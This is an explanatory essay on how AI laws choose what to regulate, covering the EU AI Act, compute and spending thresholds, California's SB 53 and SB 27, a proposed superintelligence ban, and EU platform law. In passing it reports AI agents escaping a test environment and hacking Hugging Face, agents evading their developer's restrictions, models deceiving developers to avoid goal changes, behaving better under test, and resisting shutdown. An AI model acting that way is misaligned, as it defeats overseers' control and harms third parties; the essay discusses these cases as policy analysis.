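The European Commission wanted its 2021 draft of the AI Act to be technology-neutral and to last. The draft's definition of AI relied on a list of techniques, but most duties depended on what a system was for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and migration. Users had to be told that a chatbot was a machine, and most other systems faced no new duties.

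This worked for a product with one purpose. A company selling exam-grading software would state that purpose in its instructions, the law would class the software as high-risk, and the company would test how accurately and fairly it graded. The developer of a large language model has no such purpose to state, because customers may use the model to grade exams, summarize police files or write birthday poems. Under the draft, the developer might have had to prepare for every high-risk use, or might have avoided the high-risk rules because it intended none of those uses.

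Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that managing the risks of every conceivable high-risk use could be needlessly burdensome. EU lawmakers had discussed general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT made the problem much more urgent. It also showed that one company can develop a model and another can turn it into a product.

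Meyers and colleagues point out that lawmakers could have kept the original structure by holding the company that builds a product responsible, wherever its model came from. But those companies said they could not take responsibility for flaws in someone else's model, and model developers said they could not take responsibility for uses they had not chosen. Some in Brussels believed that certain risks came from the model itself, regardless of how it was used. A model with many uses might also have faced several conflicting sets of rules.

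The governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to a separate regime for general-purpose models, insisting in a joint paper of November 2023, which Ojanen quotes, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry associations made the same argument that month. The final Act nevertheless gave developers of these models their own duties, with stricter ones for models presumed to pose systemic risk because of their training compute.

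### Opposed readings of the redraft

Hacker and colleagues took the episode as a warning against technology-specific law, because the AI Act was out of date before it passed and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was out of date almost as soon as it passed. The Digital Services Act covers platforms that carry users' posts, so it did not cover text that a chatbot writes itself. Technology-neutral laws might therefore work better, although Hacker and colleagues said they could neither confirm nor refute this as a general claim.

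One proposal would place most duties on those who apply a model to a particular task. An employer that uses a language model to score résumés would have to manage the risks of doing so, because the model's developer could not foresee every such use. Developers would still have to follow rules against discrimination when choosing training data, since bias is easiest to correct at that stage, and disclose how well their models perform. Content moderation would start when the model generates text, because hate speech and fake news are hard to stop once they spread.

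Ojanen studied nine policy documents, including the final Act, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Act's broad, neutral definition of AI helps it cover future systems, but without its special provisions for general-purpose models, it would have been "severely outdated". In Ojanen's view, a law's durability depends on whether its provisions widen or narrow its coverage as technology changes, and the general-purpose provisions widened the Act's.

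The two readings differ partly because Hacker and colleagues classify the draft as technology-specific, since its subject is AI systems, while Ojanen considers it largely neutral because it regulated what people used AI for. Both rely on the fact that LLMs did not fit the draft. The episode supports Ojanen on this point, because the draft's definition of AI was wide enough to include ChatGPT, and the trouble came from sorting systems by intended use, which is the more neutral part of the design.

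It is weaker evidence that the new provisions will last, because the Act entered into force only in August 2024 and a provision that widens a law's coverage can still go out of date quickly. Ojanen notes that the Commission's ability to update its criteria for systemic risk is important because some capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with little compute.

Ojanen also objects that strict neutrality can leave political decisions to private bodies. When a statute says only that a high-risk system must be accurate and well supervised, someone has to decide how accurate is enough. The AI Act leaves much of that to private standards bodies in which industry has great influence, although the answers involve political judgments about fairness and rights. Specific laws go out of date sooner, but the American scholar Paul Ohm, whom Ojanen cites, sees an advantage in this because parliaments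 then have to reconsider them. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can have the same effect.

Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, want to fix the EU's AI Act by making it more technology-neutral. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. They accept that a technical criterion can be justified if it is a reasonable proxy for risk, and that the compute threshold helped regulators get started. But they doubt the threshold will remain a good proxy, and they expect the EU's AI Office to rely on it less as officials learn to assess models directly. Direct assessment should be feasible because few companies make such models.

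They also found a gap in reporting duties below the threshold. Suppose someone dies after using a chatbot that is not in a high-risk category and is built on a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model's developer has no specific duty under the Act to report the death, and only the chatbot company might have to, under general product-safety rules. Above the threshold, the model's developer must report serious incidents to the authorities but has no specific duty to warn other companies that have built products on the same model.

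Meyers and colleagues propose that every company in the AI value chain should share whatever information the others need to prevent or investigate harm. They call this "value-chain neutrality", because the duty would not assume that one company makes the model, another builds the product and a third uses it. It would also suit AI agents, which may combine several models and move between tasks that no single company planned. This is a good way to deal with incidents after release, whatever happens to the compute threshold.

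Their suggested alternative to compute, the number of users, is technology-neutral but less convincing for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and a rule based on user numbers would not have covered them because they were not yet serving any customers.

### Regulating uses and harms instead of AI

Some writers oppose any law specifically about AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term too vague to regulate. Colorado's law defines an AI system as a machine-based one that "infers from the inputs" how to generate outputs, and the paper challenges readers to explain how this definition excludes an ordinary light switch. It argues that the law should instead punish bad outcomes however they are caused, for example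 by banning discrimination itself.

Broad definitions of AI can cover ordinary software such as spreadsheets, though the light switch is a debatable example because it doesn't obviously infer anything. The objection applies much less to a compute threshold, because ordinary software doesn't take 10^26 operations to train.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has a financial interest in light regulation of developers. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for the firm, Perault (2025) argues that governments have long regulated computers by their use. No special law governed the protocols that carry web pages and email, but a person who commits fraud by email is still guilty of fraud. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer goes to prison, though no separate legal regime governs how to make hammers. Perault adds that rules on model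 development favor large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers. He would instead spend public money on enforcement, for example by training prosecutors to build cases involving AI.

A hammer is a convenient comparison because it is simple and can hurt only a few people at a time. Governments do regulate how companies make cars and medicines, since a driver or patient cannot check the brakes or the dose. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like a hammer or a medicine, and the answer may differ between a small model that drafts emails and a large frontier model that can find security flaws.

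Brian Williamson, a consultant writing in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis, compares AI with steam and electricity. Regulators waited for specific dangers to appear and then dealt with them. Rail safety rules that made sense for steam trains still made sense when railways switched to diesel and electric power. Williamson applies the same reasoning to mass surveillance. If AI makes it cheap, the country may need a surveillance law that applies whether people or machines search the databases. A law that restricted only AI could also keep a less safe human process in use.

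The surveillance example is persuasive, because the harm is the same whoever does the watching. Steam is a less helpful precedent. In 1852, after many deadly explosions, the US Congress required pressure tests for the boilers of passenger steamboats. Legislators had waited until the danger was clear, as Williamson recommends, but their rule covered the machine as well as how people used it.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that regulation focus on specific tasks until there is more evidence, because harm often arises when people interact with AI rather than during training. But it makes an exception for export controls, since a government cannot restrict the export of a technology without defining it.

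How well existing law works also depends on enforcement. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) agrees that many current laws, including copyright and consumer protection law, can apply to AI products. But it finds that consumer protection cases have been isolated, limited to a few jurisdictions, and have not yet set meaningful precedents worldwide. The largest copyright recovery on record came from Anthropic in 2025, but it was a settlement, so it left no appeal court ruling for others to follow. This limited record supports funding enforcement, as Perault suggests, but it also gives reason to doubt that old laws are already dealing with the problem.

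### Dangers that arise before a customer uses the model

A use-based law is weakest against harm that happens before a model has customers. Thieves can steal a model's weights from the developer's servers, a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and agents can escape during a test, as OpenAI's did. Existing hacking laws fit that last case poorly because they generally punish people who intend to break in. Hugging Face could still sue for its losses, but only after the harm had occurred.

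Defenders of liability can answer that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance, which is true up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a startup has $50 million and could spend $2 million on security that would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving to society is $10 million, so the security is worth buying. But the startup can lose no more than $50 million, so its own expected saving is only $500,000, and it has a financial reason not to buy. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers could price the risk. A very large company could pay damages for the whole accident, but they would not bring back anyone it killed.

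Maxwell and Bourreau generally favor neutral standards but accept a related exception when the danger is high and compliance is hard to verify. In such cases, a rule that demands only a result may be inappropriate. They give nuclear power plants as the example, as do Wang and colleagues. Frontier models meet both conditions if they could cause a catastrophe, since even their developers cannot test for everything a model may do.

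AEI would dispute that condition. It calls the possibility of AI killing people "tiny but grossly hyped", and says that rules like New York's will probably cause more deaths, by delaying useful inventions, than they prevent. It estimates neither number. The article appeared a year before the Hugging Face hack, which killed nobody but showed that agents could get out of a developer's control and damage another company. A duty to write a safety plan and report accidents is also unlikely to delay a medical discovery by much, though delay is a more serious argument against licensing or a ban.

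The precautions could also be technology-neutral if a statute required anyone whose work might foreseeably kill fifty people to take reasonable care, whether the work involved chemicals, viruses or software. But before a training run, a developer would not know whether the statute applied, because nobody yet knows what the finished model can do. Koops warned about this lack of certainty, which is one reason legislators who want precautions during training turn to compute.

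### How neutral is a compute threshold?

Meyers and colleagues say that compute thresholds break with technological neutrality, and Ojanen calls the breach partial. How far the thresholds depart from neutrality depends on what each writer means by the term.

A compute threshold is largely neutral between model designs, because a developer can change the architecture completely without changing the total compute used in training. In this respect it is more neutral than a rule about "language models".

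A training-compute threshold treats large and small training runs differently. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a second trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 because its training data is better. California's law covers only the first model, although people could use and misuse both in the same ways. This is discrimination under the principle that the law should treat equivalent technologies equally. The threshold also gives developers a small incentive to prefer methods that need less training compute, such as distillation or longer reasoning when the model is used, whether or not those methods are safer.

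Emissions trading limits harm directly, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever power station emits it. A compute threshold differs from this kind of neutral rule because training operations harm nobody by themselves. It is more like a tax on engine size meant to discourage speeding. The tax applies to every manufacturer, however the engine works, but a small turbocharged car can go just as fast and be taxed less.

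Meyers and colleagues would allow unequal treatment for an objective reason, such as a difference in risk. A large training run is more likely than a small one to produce an ability that no model has had before, which is a good reason to watch large runs more closely. That reason does not apply to two equally capable models trained with different amounts of compute, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations suggests that such pairs may already be common at the frontier.

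## Rules based on what a model can do or who builds it

A rule based on capability covers two equally dangerous models even if one took a third as much computation to train. A rule based on the developer also covers both if both companies are large enough, and it can reach careless conduct that doesn't involve a particular model. Both approaches require regulators to measure something harder to determine than the number of operations used in training.

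### Testing for a dangerous ability

A capability-based rule needs a list of abilities, and California law already contains one. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a model that does any of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
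- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 uses this list to describe the harms developers must plan for. A legislature could instead use it to decide which models to cover.

An evaluator might test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by building an isolated copy of a company's network with some weaknesses in it, then telling the model to copy a protected file. The evaluator would repeat the test on many networks, and the law would set a success rate above which a model counts as dangerous. Biological risks are harder to test, since nobody can responsibly let a model make a real pathogen. Evaluators instead rely on written questions and harmless substitutes, or compare how well beginners do laboratory work with and without the model's help.

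Scores depend heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. Getting a model to show its full ability is known as elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, extra tools, more attempts, or further training to stop the model from refusing. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2 percent chance of showing an ability on each attempt, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it, and will probably report that the model lacks it. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluation result can also become outdated after release, when someone connects the model to better software.

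A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mention early experiments in which models seemed willing to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though they add that researchers disagree about whether such experiments predict behavior outside the laboratory. A law that depends on test results may therefore give good scores more legal weight than they deserve.

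A cut-off based on test scores would also be hard to apply. Suppose a statute sets it at 60 successes in 100 tasks, and a model completes 57. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in each direction, so a different set of equally hard tasks could easily put the model over the cut-off. By contrast, two laboratories that test the same toy for lead should get nearly the same number. People would also argue about what "expert-level" means, because help from a competent graduate student is very different from help from the world's best specialist.

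Most of these results arrive after training. Developers can test intermediate versions and extrapolate from smaller models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous traits to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. It may not be possible to say whether a model has some of these traits until training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Since the public learns most of what it knows about these abilities from the large developers, less testing could leave everyone worse informed.

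A statute could remove that incentive by requiring tests of every model above a compute threshold and letting the results decide only the safeguards, but compute would then again determine which models the law covers. SB 53 also sets coverage by compute, but it requires less, mostly disclosure. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, a legislative committee amended the bill to require developers to state capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded them and document any response.

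### The EU's power to designate a model

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts.

An annex to the AI Act lists the criteria. Several describe what went into the model: its parameters, the size and quality of its training data, and the computation, money, time or energy used to train it. Others measure its reach by the number of business customers and registered users. The Commission also considers the kinds of material the model takes in and produces, such as biological sequences. Only one criterion is directly about ability. It covers benchmark results, the number of tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

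This lets the Commission designate an unusually efficient model that a count of operations would miss. The developer's willingness to look for problems also matters less, because officials can evaluate the model themselves. But designation is hard to predict, because the annex doesn't say how to weigh its criteria and gives almost no numbers apart from the figure of 10,000 business users. A company training a model with 8 × 10^24 operations cannot work out from the list whether the Commission will designate the model. A company that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

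For duties such as evaluation and incident reporting, that uncertainty is tolerable. It would be much harder to accept in a criminal law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would base a prohibition on what an AI system can do. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

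The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The summary also lists unauthorized cyberattacks among the capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. All advanced AI development would stop until that agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

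The words "easily be modified" deal sensibly with weak elicitation, because a developer could not escape the ban merely by training a model to refuse. But the definition does not settle which humans the system has to match, and a developer who could go to prison needs to know. A current chatbot already outperforms most individuals across a broad range of tasks, since few people can write a working program, translate Korean and summarize a contract. If the system has to match the best specialist in every field, the ban would begin much later.

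Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement does describe more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and it says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. It also cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies. If an unauthorized cyberattack shows that a system has a banned trait, the ban would probably cover models that people use for ordinary work.

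Sanders and Casar could reply that they wrote the bill because the danger is already here. The bill would also let the agency supervise the removal of a capability, so some developers could probably repair a system instead of destroying it. But many dangerous abilities are part of useful ones. A model that can manage a company's servers can stop programs, including a program meant to shut the model down. The danger comes from a tendency to do this against instructions, and a ban on that tendency would cover far fewer systems than a ban on the ability.

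Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban is permanent and the United States would impose it alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Reason reported that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban targets something a developer does, so officials could look for that activity in the company's records as well as in test results.

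### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025 that frontier-AI law should cover the large businesses at the frontier, whatever they are building. They would rather not make a law's coverage depend on unsettled questions about models. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and now works at OpenAI, which such a law would almost certainly cover.

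They begin with the failures of model-based thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small version beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Hundreds of such small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, but a threshold for individual models would miss them.

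Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect compute to become harder to count. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, somebody has to decide whether the lost work counts. A model that keeps learning after release has no final total. And if a covered model invents a more efficient design, a drafter has to decide whether a new model built on that design is also covered, even if its training stayed below the threshold. These questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently, and developers could exploit the differences.

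The central step in their argument is that some serious risks are not properties of a model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that a new employee is a saboteur. It might quietly abolish the internal body that checks its safety decisions. Or it might use a powerful model only inside the company, for example to trade on financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the staff and software around the model.

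Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. An evaluator who tested the two separately might find little wrong with either. But the agent could still get that knowledge from the weaker model, depending on how the company runs its systems.

They do not think regulating uses would solve the problem. A company's customers can rarely detect deception that a model learned in training, and use-based laws can burden many people. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, might have required an employer that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

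That leaves the company, which is easier for legislators to keep track of. The list of businesses at the frontier changes much more slowly than the models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any person or company that:

- spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year; or
- plans to spend more than $1 billion on it in the current year.

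Covered research means work on models trained on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and show adaptability or reasoning comparable to a human's. A drug company that spent $2 billion on models of protein structure would probably not be covered. So the test still depends a little on the kind of model a company wants to build, although officials can judge that aim before training starts.

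A developer also can't easily escape this test by changing one model. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can cut it by 6 percent and fall below California's threshold with almost no loss of ability. The same cut would hardly change a billion-dollar budget that also pays for staff, experiments and other models. To get below the spending threshold, the company would have to do much less research and risk falling behind its competitors.

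The duties would change as well. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but companies constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so it can be unclear when a model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, including in models it has not released. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially. They leave open how strict the rest of the regime should be, from disclosure alone to the kind of licenses and constant inspections used for nuclear power.

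### Banks and drug companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with financial institutions, many of which face different rules in the United States depending on their size. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve products one at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once a pill has shipped, what the manufacturer does later usually won't make it more dangerous.

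A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers resembles the bank's product. The company can change its instructions, connect it to new tools or weaken its monitoring at any time. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the chatbot, one successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy. Model weights that anyone can download are closer to the pill. The developer cannot alter the copies once they are out, so reviewing each model before release matters more than continuing to supervise the company.

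Banking also shows how a size test can go wrong. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold that automatically triggers the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed the following March, and the government treated its failure as a threat to the whole banking system. That is a reason to choose the threshold carefully and to let regulators apply stricter rules below it, as bank regulators had some power to do.

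### Small companies, open weights and restructuring

A spending test works least well for a cheap, dangerous model from a small company. At recent rates of progress, better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a model with a given ability about fourfold a year, so a model that needs $100 million of computation today would need about $6 million in two years. A company with thirty employees could then train it, and a billion-dollar spending test would not cover that company.

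A spending threshold could miss even a fairly large training run. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, a company that spent $900 million a year and put a fifth of it into one run could use about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, well over California's threshold. Legislators can lower the dollar figure, and AB 1 uses $100 million for its heaviest duties. But the lower they set it, the weaker the argument that only a handful of wealthy companies will have to comply.

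Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that highly dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer if this happens. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models. They also think the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the newest risks would appear there first. That is plausible, but it means a spending test would be only one part of a regulatory system.

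Open weights widen the gap. If a developer that spends $3 billion a year releases a model, a spending test covers the developer but not a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy. If a small company releases the model, the test covers neither. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible supplement, special requirements for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. They would use it cautiously because capability is hard to test, but it would give a regulator some authority over a small company once the danger was clear.

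Restructuring is a smaller problem. A developer could divide its research among five subsidiaries, each spending $300 million, so that none reached $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long dealt with such maneuvers. Banking regulators look for common control, labor law sometimes treats several companies as one integrated enterprise, and courts can disregard a corporate boundary that exists only to avoid liability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that with so few companies at the frontier, such an attempt would be obvious.

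Those doctrines help less when a developer keeps honest accounts but did not pay an ordinary market price for its computing. A cloud company might give a laboratory $2 billion worth of computing in return for shares, or a developer might run its own chips for far less than it would cost to rent them. A statute based on spending therefore needs a rule for valuing computing that nobody paid for in cash.

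### Laws that combine the tests

California's SB 53 already combines a test for the model with a test for the company. It requires the fuller safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (MultiState, 2025). The legislative committee that first added a revenue condition wanted to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly.

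Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poorer guide to how much dangerous research it does. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, so it would face only SB 53's lighter duties even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory, but outsiders can check revenue more easily because companies already report it for tax and usually have auditors.

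*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, says that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Under the law, developers design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. This works only if the law covers the companies that hold the important evidence about risk and the state has enough staff to examine what they send. Leaving out a laboratory that has a frontier model but no revenue would deprive the state of important evidence, while including hundreds of harmless startups would make it harder for staff to examine every submission.

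SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a spending test with a compute test. To count as a "very large frontier developer", a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta unveiled the bill on December 7, 2026, White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, written for the privacy association IAPP.

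| Rule | Condition on the company | Condition on a model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | None | Over 10^26 operations | Release and incident reports |
| SB 53, large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations | Published safety framework as well |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion in yearly research spending, past or planned | None, but the research must aim at general abilities | Left open |
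| SB 27 | Over $1 billion in frontier research spending in 12 months | At least one over 10^25 operations | Limits on AI research and regular reports |

SB 27 covers such a narrow group because of the duties it would impose. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that these companies may use for frontier research. After a model's weights last changed, a company would also have to wait before using the model to speed up its own AI research, though it could serve the model to customers in the meantime. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories and reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

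A compute threshold for single models would not be enough on its own, because the cap applies to how a company divides its computing among all its projects. But SB 27's cap and waiting period apply only to models above 10^25 operations, so a laboratory could do its research with smaller ones. Since algorithms keep improving, a new model just below that threshold might be better than the older, larger models the waiting period would allow. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, think this exemption may be a serious weakness and recommend removing or revising it.

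Size could also affect whether a company is covered. Only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a company could shift its research toward smaller models and fall outside the definition. Large developers might also leave some research to startups, which could use the large developers' models without a waiting period. Rules about common control would not stop that if the startups were truly independent. Each developer may also choose how to measure its computing, so a company with several types of chip could assign them in whatever way made its research share look smallest. Independent checks of those figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

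Some compute condition may still be worth keeping because it lets the developer of a small model know that a law does not apply, without paying for capability tests or arguing about what the tests mean. In a June 2026 exchange between Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, Achiam faulted standards based on FLOP and Shavit defended them as protection for small models. That protection is useful to university groups and startups, but much less so under SB 27, whose $1 billion condition already excludes them. The compute condition in SB 27 mainly protects small models built by very large companies, and Lifland and colleagues expect those companies to use these models to get around the law.

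## How social media laws choose whom to regulate

Laws on social media and other online platforms apply to services that let people do certain things, such as post to strangers or buy from outside sellers, and several add duties once a service has enough users. They rarely depend on how a company built its software or how much it spent on research. A company that ranks posts with a huge neural network can have the same basic duties as one that lists them by date.

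| Law | What a covered service does | Size test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Spreads its users' material to the public, or searches the web | Strictest duties from 45 million monthly EU users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Provides a listed service, such as an app store or social network | Turnover or market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users | 10% of worldwide turnover, more for repeat offenses |
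| UK Online Safety Act | Lets users share content, runs a search engine or publishes pornography | Extra duties from 3, 7 or 34 million monthly UK users, depending on features | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australia's minimum-age law | Lets users interact socially and post | None | A$49.5 million |
| US Section 230 | Hosts or passes on other people's material | None | None, since the law protects companies |

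### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, explains that the DSA has rules for all online platforms and a stricter set for the largest. Very large platforms must assess the risks they pose to society and reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of their advertisements, give researchers access to some data, and offer users an option without profiling for every recommendation feed.

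These stricter rules start at an average of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the Commission must adjust the number if the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. Keeping this user threshold up to date is much easier than updating a compute threshold, because better software does not change the size of the EU's population.

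In November 2026 the European Commission listed 28 services above the threshold, from YouTube, with 417 million monthly users, down to the pornography site XNXX, with 45 million. The list includes Google Maps, Booking.com and Wikipedia, which few people would call social media. The Commission added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) in August.

A law can cover just one part of a product. WhatsApp is on the list because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, which had 51.7 million monthly users in the first half of 2025. WhatsApp's private messaging is not affected, according to a report carried by WKZO, an American radio station.

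### Disputes over who counts as a user

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second business makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, a figure based on outside sellers' share of its sales. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), Zalando could not tell which users had seen outside sellers' listings, so the Commission could assume that all of them had.

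Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". The complaint is reasonable. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, and only the first figure is above the threshold. The Commission's list gives AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, 104 million users, but other reports from 2026 give it almost twice as many. Heim and Koessler rated user numbers as easy to measure, but these cases suggest that a regulator first has to define what counts as using a service.

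Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the DSA violated its freedom to conduct a business and treated platforms unequally. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), the court reasoned that the distinction was not arbitrary because a platform with more than 45 million users can expose a large number of people to illegal content. Legislators did not have to show that Amazon was more dangerous per customer than a smaller shop.

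Companies have had more success with procedural challenges. The Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee, based partly on their user numbers, to pay for its supervision. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU annuls DSA fees for Meta and TikTok*, the General Court annulled the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of procedural errors, though only temporarily.

A user count can also fall. The Commission withdrew the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025 after finding that it had fewer than 45 million users, and the extra duties ended four months later. By contrast, a model that exceeds a compute threshold stays above it even if nobody uses the model any more.

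### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

By early December 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA, worth €870 million in total.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million in December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million in May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million in July 2026 | 28 months |

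The AliExpress fine concerned illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. The company called the fine disproportionate (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*) and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

The Commission has not yet fined Meta under the DSA. In December 2026, 31 months after opening proceedings, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that Meta's description of the risk barely changed over four annual assessments. Like California's SB 53, the DSA relies on each company to assess its own risks, and a company can evidently file such assessments for years without fixing the problem.

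The European Commission's enforcement has led to commitments from companies as well as fines. In April 2024 the Commission threatened emergency measures against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and made a binding commitment that August. Meta has also agreed to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

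### The Digital Markets Act's gatekeepers

The DMA concerns market power rather than harmful content. It applies to *gatekeepers*, large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets numerical conditions, set out in the text of Article 3 published by Prighter:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same listed service in at least three member states; and
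- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service.

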